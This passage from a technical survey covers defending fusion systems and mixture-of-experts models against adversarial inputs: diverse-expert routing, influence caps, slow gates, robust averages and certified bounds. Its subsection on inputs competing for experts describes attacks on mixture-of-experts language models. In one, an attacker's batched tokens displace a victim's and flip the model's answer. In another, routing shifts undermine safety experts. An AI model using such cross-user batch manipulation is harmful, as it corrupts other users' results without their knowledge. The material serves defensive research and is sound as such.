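Experts offer more redundancy if they rely on different parts of the input. Feng, Ma and Dai (October 2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, apply this idea to graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. Their model, RGMoE, classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. A training penalty pushes the experts to rely on different neighbours, so a few false neighbours may leave some experts unaffected. Those experts then have a role similar to a clean sensor's.

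Robust experts help only if the router sends attacked nodes to them. In an ordinary graph model with 48 experts, about a fifth of the experts largely resisted a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern during training that later triggers a chosen prediction. But the router sent fewer than 20 per cent of the attacked nodes to these experts. RGMoE therefore flags nodes on which the experts disagree unusually strongly, and trains the router to rely less on the original prediction for those nodes.

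Feng and colleagues tested RGMoE against three backdoor attacks, one attack that adds or deletes links and one that inserts false nodes. On a large citation network, the backdoor attacks succeeded in 96 to 99.6 per cent of cases against a standard graph network and in 0.02 to 3.24 per cent against RGMoE. When 10 per cent of the links were changed, RGMoE's accuracy was 39.94 per cent and the standard network's was 34.52 per cent. This gain is modest, since the standard network's accuracy was 64.45 per cent without an attack. With false nodes, RGMoE's accuracy was 63.33 per cent and the standard network's was 58.79 per cent.

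The router's contribution depends on the data. On the large citation network, one of the backdoor attacks succeeded in 0.02 per cent of cases against the full model, 2.00 per cent when the experts were chosen at random, and 90.87 per cent without the diversity penalty. On Cora, a much smaller citation network, the same attack succeeded in 0.30 per cent of cases against the full model and 61.19 per cent when the experts were chosen at random.

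All five attacks predate RGMoE, and none was designed to mislead its router. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that makes the experts agree on the wrong class, because the router is trained to treat disagreement as a warning sign. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach to defeat the dropout detector. This approach might be harder against RGMoE, since the experts rely on different neighbours and the attacker controls only some of those neighbours.

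### When inputs compete for the same expert

Language models also use mixtures of experts. In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) found that safety behaviour in such models is concentrated in a small share of the experts and is sensitive to routing changes caused by the input.

Routing can also create a weakness between users. To use hardware efficiently, a server often processes several users' inputs in one batch, and some designs limit how many tokens each expert can accept. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that one user's tokens can then displace another's. The usual limit is

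capacity = k · C · B · T / n, rounded to a whole number,

where B is the number of inputs, T the number of tokens in each, n the number of experts and C an allowance for uneven demand. If C is 1, the experts have just enough places in total.

Suppose two users each send a two-token input, the router ranks expert 1 first for all four tokens, and that expert can process only two. A router that assigns tokens in order sends the first user's tokens to expert 1. Depending on the design, the second user's tokens then go to another expert or skip the expert layer. The first user's input may therefore change the second user's result, even though the second user's input is unchanged.

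The attack works only if each expert has a capacity limit, routing depends on the order of the batch, and the attacker's inputs are in the same batch as the victim's. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated it on Mixtral, an open language model with eight experts per layer and two experts per token. Mixtral is not vulnerable by default because it has no capacity limit, so they added one of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens. The attacker controlled seven of the eight inputs, saw the model's output scores and always placed the victim's input last.

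The victim's input asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Filling one expert's places changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. Before the attack, the correct answer was only slightly more likely than the wrong one, at 25.9 per cent against about 20 per cent. The same attacking inputs also changed the model's answer for one of two similar sums. The attack worked when C was 0.8 or 1.6 but failed when C was 2 or more, or when the victim's input came first.

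Hayes and colleagues could also block a chosen expert if they had access to the model's internals. Six of the victim's 12 tokens had used that expert, and the attack displaced all six from it.

This attack resembles an attack on a clean sensor more than the other router attacks do, because it leaves the victim's data intact. A fusion system could have the same weakness if camera and LiDAR tokens shared an expert layer with limited capacity. Tokens from an altered camera image might then take places that the LiDAR tokens needed. Hayes and colleagues did not test such a system.

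Removing the limit on tokens per expert, or setting it to the total number of tokens in the batch, prevents the attack completely but can waste memory and computation. Hayes and colleagues also suggest three partial fixes: a higher limit, a random batch order, or choosing experts at random in proportion to their weights. Their attack failed against each of these, but it used a simple random search, and a stronger attack might succeed. For sensitive requests, an operator could run the model twice with different batch orders and investigate any large difference between the outputs.

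## Limiting how much any one sensor can influence the result

Most of the defences described so far are meant to stop an attacker from misleading the gate. A designer can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. The simplest way is to set an *influence cap*, an upper limit on the fusion weight of any one stream.

### What a cap guarantees

Suppose an attacker controls stream 1, and no weight can exceed a cap c. The fused result is

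z = w₁h₁ + (1 − w₁)m,

where m is the mixture of the other streams, each in proportion to its own fusion weight. Subtracting m from both sides gives

z − m = w₁(h₁ − m).

If all the streams' outputs lie within a distance D of each other, the attacked stream's output h₁ also lies within D of m, because m is a weighted average of the other outputs. With its weight capped at c, the attacked stream can therefore move the result at most cD from m. For example, if the cap is 0.5 and the outputs never differ by more than 30 metres, it can move the result at most 15 metres.

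A designer can impose the cap by blending the gate's weights with equal weights:

wᵢ′ = (1 − λ)wᵢ + λ/n,

where n is the number of streams. No weight can then exceed 1 − λ + λ/n. With three streams and λ = 0.6, every weight lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

This limit holds whatever the gate has learned, which matters because no amount of testing on clean data can establish what that is. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proves a related point by constructing two models that differ only in how they react to one input feature. That feature is always zero in the test data, so the models have the same test accuracy, calibration and confidence. When the feature was active, their accuracies were 0.82 and 0.41. A learned gate could have a similar reaction that testing misses, but its weights could not exceed a cap built into the formula.

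### Where the guarantee stops

The bound is useful only if D is small. If nothing limits the camera's reading and the LiDAR correctly measures 20 metres, a false camera reading of 1,020 metres moves the result by 500 metres even with the camera's weight capped at 0.5. Rejecting readings beyond 200 metres reduces the largest shift to 90 metres, which is still far too much for a car that has to brake. For feature vectors, the designer can shrink any vector longer than R to length R, so that D is at most 2R.

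A joint gate leaves another gap, because the attacked stream can change how the gate divides the remaining weight. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR both read 20 metres, a less accurate radar reads 26, and the cap is 0.6. The gate gives the LiDAR 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so the fused distance is 21.2 metres. An altered camera image that swaps the weights of the LiDAR and the radar raises it to 23.6 metres, although the camera's own reading and weight stay the same. If the clean streams lie within a distance d of each other, the result can move up to

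cD + (1 − c)d

from the mixture that the clean streams would have given without the attack. A gate that scores each stream separately largely avoids the second term.

With only two streams, the cap c cannot be below 1/2, because the weights add up to 1. If c is 1/2, both weights are fixed at 1/2 and the gate has no effect. A car with one camera and one LiDAR therefore cannot use a cap to hold an attacked sensor's influence below D/2. With n streams, the lowest possible cap is 1/n.

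The cap also applies only to the weighted sum. It does not limit the influence of camera features that have already entered the LiDAR branch, and later layers may amplify any shift the cap allows.

In a Kalman filter, a cap on the gain slows an attack without limiting its final effect. Suppose the gain is 0.1, no other sensor corrects the estimate, and a false reading stays 10 metres from the true position. The error is 1 metre after one step and 6.5 metres after ten, and continues to grow towards 10 metres.

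### The cost of a cap

A cap also prevents the gate from excluding a failed sensor. Suppose the cap is 0.7, and a failed camera reads 40 metres while the LiDAR correctly reads 20. An uncapped gate that detects the failure can give the LiDAR all the weight and return 20 metres. The capped gate must give the camera a weight of 0.3, so it returns 26 metres.

The table compares this case with an attack that gives the false camera reading as much weight as the cap allows.

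| Cap | Gate favours the LiDAR | Gate favours the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 m | 30 m |
| 0.7 | 26 m | 34 m |
| 0.85 | 23 m | 37 m |
| None | 20 m | 40 m |

Each metre that the cap saves when the gate is wrong costs a metre when the gate is right. If the gate favours the wrong sensor in a share p of such disagreements, the average error in metres is

20 [(1 − p)(1 − c) + pc].

When p is below one half, meaning the gate is right more often than wrong, the average error falls as c rises, so a cap increases it. The case for a cap is stronger if large errors do disproportionate harm. The average squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is lowest when c = 1 − p. With p = 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 and the average squared error is 84, compared with 120 without a cap and 100 with equal weights.

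A designer could estimate p from records of ordinary faults, but the estimate would be too low if an attacker can choose when and how to mislead the gate.

As a compromise, the designer could drop a sensor completely when it stops sending data and apply the cap only to sensors that are still reporting. This removes the cap's drawback for a dead camera, but not for one facing the sun. It also lets an attacker remove a clean sensor by silencing it. Alternatively, the system could weight the sensors separately in each region of the scene, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for camera and radar. The designer could then use a strict cap for the lane ahead and a looser one elsewhere.

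Capping a sensor's influence may add less error in trained networks than the 6 metres in the example. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a detector that merges camera and LiDAR features on a top-down map. Unweighted averaging, the strictest possible cap for two sensors, did best overall among the fusion operators tested on MultiCorrupt, a driving dataset with corrupted sensor data, though the best choice depended on the type of corruption.

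In Tao and colleagues' driving test, by contrast, equal weighting did much worse than learned weights. Training may explain part of the difference. SB-BEVFusion was trained on a shuffled mixture of samples with both sensors, only the camera or only the LiDAR, which probably made its later layers more tolerant of a bad input. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) recommends similar training, with both sensors present in half the samples and each one missing in a quarter. These experiments concern faults, so they help estimate how much a cap reduces performance but not how much it protects against an attacker.

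### Gates that change slowly

Even under a cap of 0.7, a tiny change to the input could make a two-stream gate jump from 0.3 to 0.7. A designer can prevent this by limiting how fast the weight changes. In a softmax with temperature T, the weight of the first of two streams is

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/T)).

Its slope with respect to the score difference is w₁(1 − w₁)/T, which peaks at 1/(4T) when the weights are equal. If the score difference changes by at most L per unit of input, a perturbation of size ε moves the weight by at most

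Lε / (4T).

With L = 2, T = 1 and ε = 0.1, the weight can move by at most 0.05.

This combines with the cap. If the attacked encoder's output changes by at most K per unit of input, and the two streams' outputs were a distance D apart before the attack, the fused result moves by at most

cKε + LεD / (4T).

The cap limits the effect of the false content, and the slow gate limits the effect of the reweighting.

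Raising T tightens the bound, but training can undo this. A network trained with T = 5 can learn scores five times as large, which makes L five times as large too. If the scores stay the same, the gate responds less to real faults. When a failed camera's score is 3 below the other sensor's, the camera's weight is 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.35 at T = 5. In the example with readings of 20 and 40 metres, this raises the fused distance from about 21 to 27 metres.

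The designer therefore has to limit L, usually by restricting how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of these limits is an upper bound on L. *LipSSD* (2026) applies such limits to an object detector that uses only images. Even without adversarial training, the detector found objects that an attack hid from an ordinary detector. The limits also worked alongside adversarial training. This shows that the restriction is practical in a detector, but a gate has a different task. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) sets different limits for layers with different roles, to handle faulty sensors.

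The bound is useful only for small perturbations. With the same L and T, it allows the CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 1.74 from the discussion of certificates to shift the weight by up to 0.87. If an attacker can replace the whole image, only the cap still limits the weight.

### Bounds for other fusion rules

Altinses and Schwung (2025), in *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders*, derive similar limits for three ways of merging features, in order to stabilize training. If Lₖ is the sensitivity of encoder k, they find that the overall sensitivity is at most ΣLₖ when the features are added and at most √(ΣLₖ²) when they are concatenated. Concatenation loses this advantage if an attacker can change only sensor k's input, because a change of size ε then moves the merged features by at most Lₖε under either method.

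Their third method multiplies each stream's features by the average of its match scores with the other streams. Its sensitivity is at most

4M²R²,

where M limits how much the learned matrices can stretch a vector and R is the greatest length of a feature vector. With M = 1, doubling R from 1 to 2 raises the bound from 4 to 16. If R has no limit, neither does the bound. These attention weights also don't add up to 1, so the argument for the influence cap doesn't apply to them.

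A more recent analysis covers weights that respond to the input. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *RiVaT-Fuse*, combine a photograph of the retina with a patient's records to grade diabetic eye disease. They give each stream a *trust matrix* instead of a single weight, so the system can trust a stream more for some features than for others. The fused vector h solves Hh = b. H is the sum of the two trust matrices plus a small constant multiple of the identity matrix, and b contains the trust-weighted features plus terms for their interaction. If a change to the input alters these by ΔH and Δb, then

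‖Δh‖ ≤ (‖Δb‖ + ‖ΔH‖ ‖h‖) / μ,

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the altered H. The design keeps μ at 0.104 or higher.

The ΔH term is the effect of reweighting, and Xu and colleagues warn that omitting it is wrong when the trust matrices adapt. To use the inequality as protection against an attack, a designer would also have to limit how much a given change to the photograph can alter H and b.

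Their tests with random noise show that adapting the weights can help or harm. They compared the normal system with one that kept the trust scores from the clean photograph. Under strong noise, adapting raised agreement with the reference grades from 0.334 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For swelling in the retina, however, it lowered the probability of ranking a diseased eye above a healthy one from 0.704 to 0.656. Adding noise lowered the score meant to reflect uncertainty about the photograph.

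### Averages that resist one bad reading

A designer can also replace the gate with an average that limits the effect of outliers. Suppose the LiDAR reads 20 metres, the radar 21 and an attacked camera 40. The mean is 27 metres, while the median, the middle reading, is 21. The median stays between the two clean readings whatever the camera reports.

The median protects the result only if more than half of the sensors give sound readings of the same quantity. If a car has two cameras and one LiDAR, fog or a single deceptive sign could affect both cameras and give the false readings a majority. As in the failover example, the median offers no protection once only two sensors are left.

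A *trimmed mean* removes the k highest and k lowest readings and averages the rest. It tolerates up to k false readings and needs more than 2k sensors. If five sensors read 19, 20, 21, 22 and 40 metres, removing the highest and lowest readings leaves an average of 21 metres.

Huber-type weights keep every reading but limit its pull. A reading within a distance δ of the estimate gets full weight, and one at a greater distance r gets a weight of δ/r. With δ = 2, the three readings in the first example give 21.5 metres. At that estimate, the clean readings' downward pulls of 1.5 and 0.5 metres balance the camera's upward pull of 2. The method works only if δ is well chosen and the clean readings agree to within about that distance. With only two sensors 20 metres apart, the pulls are equal and opposite, so the method cannot identify which one is wrong.

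*Covariance intersection* addresses a different problem, which is that sensors may share errors in ways the designer does not know. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Fusion Estimation with Protecting Exogenous Inputs*, use it in a system that hides private information from eavesdroppers. For readings xᵢ with reported variances Pᵢ, the fused estimate x and its variance P satisfy

1/P = Σ ωᵢ/Pᵢ and x/P = Σ ωᵢxᵢ/Pᵢ,

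where the ωᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Unlike the ordinary inverse-variance rule, this does not count each sensor as fresh, independent evidence.

It assumes that no sensor understates its variance. In the earlier example, the LiDAR reads 20 metres with a variance of 0.5, and the attacked camera reads 40 metres with a false variance of 0.1. With equal ωᵢ, the result is 36.7 metres, the same as under the ordinary rule, but the fused variance is 0.167 instead of 0.083. Designers often choose the ωᵢ that minimise the fused variance, which here would give the camera all the weight and return 40 metres.

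The table shows each rule's result for the three readings, and then with a more extreme false reading. The covariance intersection results assume equal variances and equal ωᵢ.

| Rule | Camera reads 40 m | Camera reads 400 m | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 m | 147 m | Every reading is sound |
| Median | 21 m | 21 m | More than half are sound |
| Trimmed mean, one removed at each end | 21 m | 21 m | At most one is false |
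| Huber-type weights, δ = 2 m | 21.5 m | 21.5 m | Sound readings agree closely |
| Covariance intersection | 27 m | 147 m | No reported variance is too small |

Robust averages lose some accuracy when no sensor is faulty or under attack. If three sensors have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the variance of their median is about 35 per cent higher than that of their mean. These methods also work best on quantities such as distance or position. A camera and a LiDAR may produce quite different feature values for the same car, so the median would mean little unless training had aligned the features.

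### How the weights affect the safe perturbation size

The bound by Yang and colleagues gives the size below which no perturbation can change a classifier's decision. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, adapt it to late fusion. Each stream m has a fusion weight wₘ and, as in the original bound, a sensitivity τₘ. Its margin ξₘ is now its score for the correct class minus its score for the closest rival. For an attack on both streams, the safe size is at least

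(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²).

Raising a stream's weight increases both the contribution of its margin and the damage from its sensitivity. Suppose the first stream has a margin of 3 and a sensitivity of 2, and the second has a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Choice of weights | First stream | Second stream | Safe size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.94 |
| In proportion to margin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.66 |
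| Best for this bound | 0.16 | 0.84 | 2.50 |

Favouring the more confident stream reduces the safe size here, because that stream is also much easier to disturb. The best weights are proportional to ξₘ/τₘ².

The proof uses the same weights before and after the perturbation, so it covers fixed weights but not a gate that reacts to the attacked input. For an attack on stream 1 alone, the smooth-gate bound can fill this gap. The attack can reduce the correct class's lead through the false content and through the change in weight, which makes the safe size at least

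(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / (cτ₁ + L|ξ₁ − ξ₂|/(4T)).

The example has a safe size of 2 against this attacker when the weights are fixed and equal. The guaranteed safe size falls to 0.83 with a gate that starts from equal weights and has c = 0.7, L = 2 and T = 1, though the gate may still perform better on ordinary faults. In a task with several classes, the guarantee has to hold for every rival class.

Gong and colleagues use their bound to motivate a training method that enlarges the weaker stream's margin. The weaker stream learns from the stronger one which classes to rule out, but it isn't trained to copy the stronger stream's score for the correct class. The method applies this training only to examples where the stronger stream has both a higher probability for the correct class and a larger margin.

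They tested the method on MVSA, a set of posts with images and text, and CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. The table gives percentage accuracy without noise and with the strongest Gaussian noise. PDF is Predictive Dynamic Fusion, the confidence-weighted method by Cao and colleagues.

| Method | MVSA, clean | MVSA, noisy | CREMA-D, clean | CREMA-D, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
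| Equal weights | 76.88 | 55.16 | 68.04 | 52.39 |
| Equal weights, new training | 79.50 | 63.01 | 73.71 | 57.26 |
| PDF | 79.94 | 63.09 | 67.07 | 53.33 |
| PDF, new training | 80.54 | 63.78 | 69.18 | 55.43 |

The training helped equal weights more than PDF. Gong and colleagues attribute this to PDF giving less weight to weaker streams, so improvements in those streams affect its result less. With the new training, equal weights nearly matched ordinary PDF on MVSA and beat PDF with or without that training on CREMA-D. A designer who gives up adaptive weights for security may therefore lose little accuracy under random noise. The tests did not measure robustness to targeted attacks.

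### Training the gate with single-sensor losses

If a designer keeps a learned gate, training can give it better information about which sensors deserve weight. In a design called ARGate, Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, trained an extra network for each sensor to do the whole task alone. If Jₖ is the loss of sensor k's network and J₀ the loss of the main network, the total loss is

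J₀ + α Σ wₖJₖ + β Σ (wₖ − tₖ)².

The target weight tₖ is high when Jₖ is low, so the last term trains the gate to favour sensors that predict well alone. In the middle term, the weight wₖ keeps the large loss of a dead sensor from dominating training. A later version learns the mapping from losses to targets, constrained so that a higher loss can never raise a sensor's own target.

Shim and colleagues replaced eight of the nine channels in motion-sensor data with noise and examined the weights each gate assigned. When one particular channel contained only noise, an ordinary gate often still gave it a weight near 0.4, while ARGate gave it about 0.06 to 0.1. When that channel was the only clean one, ARGate mostly gave it 0.33 to 0.45. The version of ARGate with learned targets recognised the wearer's activity 69.63 per cent of the time, compared with 62.90 per cent for the ordinary gate and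 62.06 per cent without a gate.

On a task of identifying drivers from vehicle data, with ten of 15 channels corrupted, the ordinary gate scored 62.21 per cent, lower than the 65.36 per cent scored with no gate. ARGate scored 73.85 per cent.

The targets depend on each sensor's actual errors during training, so they can penalise a confident failure as well as an uncertain one. But the system discards the extra networks after training and has no correct labels during use, so the gate has to recognise a bad sensor from its data. Shim and colleagues trained the gate only on random failures. Adding targeted attacks to the training data would give attacked sensors low targets too, although the gate might still treat data from a new attack as normal. The loss also does not impose a hard limit on the weights.

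### Separating clean and attacked features

Wang and colleagues, whose attacks on a single view badly damaged evidential fusion, also propose a defence called RDML. In the first of its two training stages, an evidential network learns from a mixture of clean and attacked data, with a penalty when the views' class probabilities disagree.

In the second stage, that network stays fixed and processes each view. Another small network turns the fixed network's evidence into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. The mask splits the view into parts the system treats as clean and attacked. A repair network tries to recover useful information from the attacked part, and an attention step reduces the influence of features that still look unreliable. Dempster's rule then combines the views.

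With one view attacked, RDML's accuracy fell from 97.79 to 88.97 per cent on PIE and from 74.40 to 48.67 per cent on Scene. Its advantage over adversarial training also varied. On Fashion, RDML scored 91.19 per cent under attack, compared with 90.70 per cent for the adversarially trained version of ECML.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the defence to see how much each contributed. The table shows percentage accuracy with one view attacked.

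| Version | PIE | Scene | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 88.97 | 48.67 | 87.25 |
| Without the pretrained network or attention | 51.62 | 48.34 | 67.56 |
| Without the mask | 5.44 | 46.13 | 11.31 |
| Without the repair network | 82.79 | 41.58 | 84.25 |
| Without attention | 87.79 | 48.18 | 86.06 |

Removing attention lowered the score by only about 1 point, well within the spread between runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from cleaning the features rather than from shifting influence away from them. The drop to 5.44 per cent without the mask probably exaggerates the mask's value, since plain TMC, which has no defence, scored 17.79 per cent in the same test. The remaining parts may not work without the mask.

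The test used the same PGD attack as the tests of the undefended methods. This attack resembled those in RDML's training and was not adapted to target the mask or the evidential network behind it. The mask's formula also includes random draws and a low temperature of 0.1, which push its values towards 0 or 1. If the random draws continue during use, ordinary PGD would get noisy or very small gradients through the mask, so the 88.97 per cent could partly reflect gradient masking. A stronger test would average over the draws and search for a change that makes the fixed network produce strong evidence for the wrong class. Dempster's rule does not cap the influence of any view, so one that got past the mask with enough false evidence could still outweigh the clean ones.
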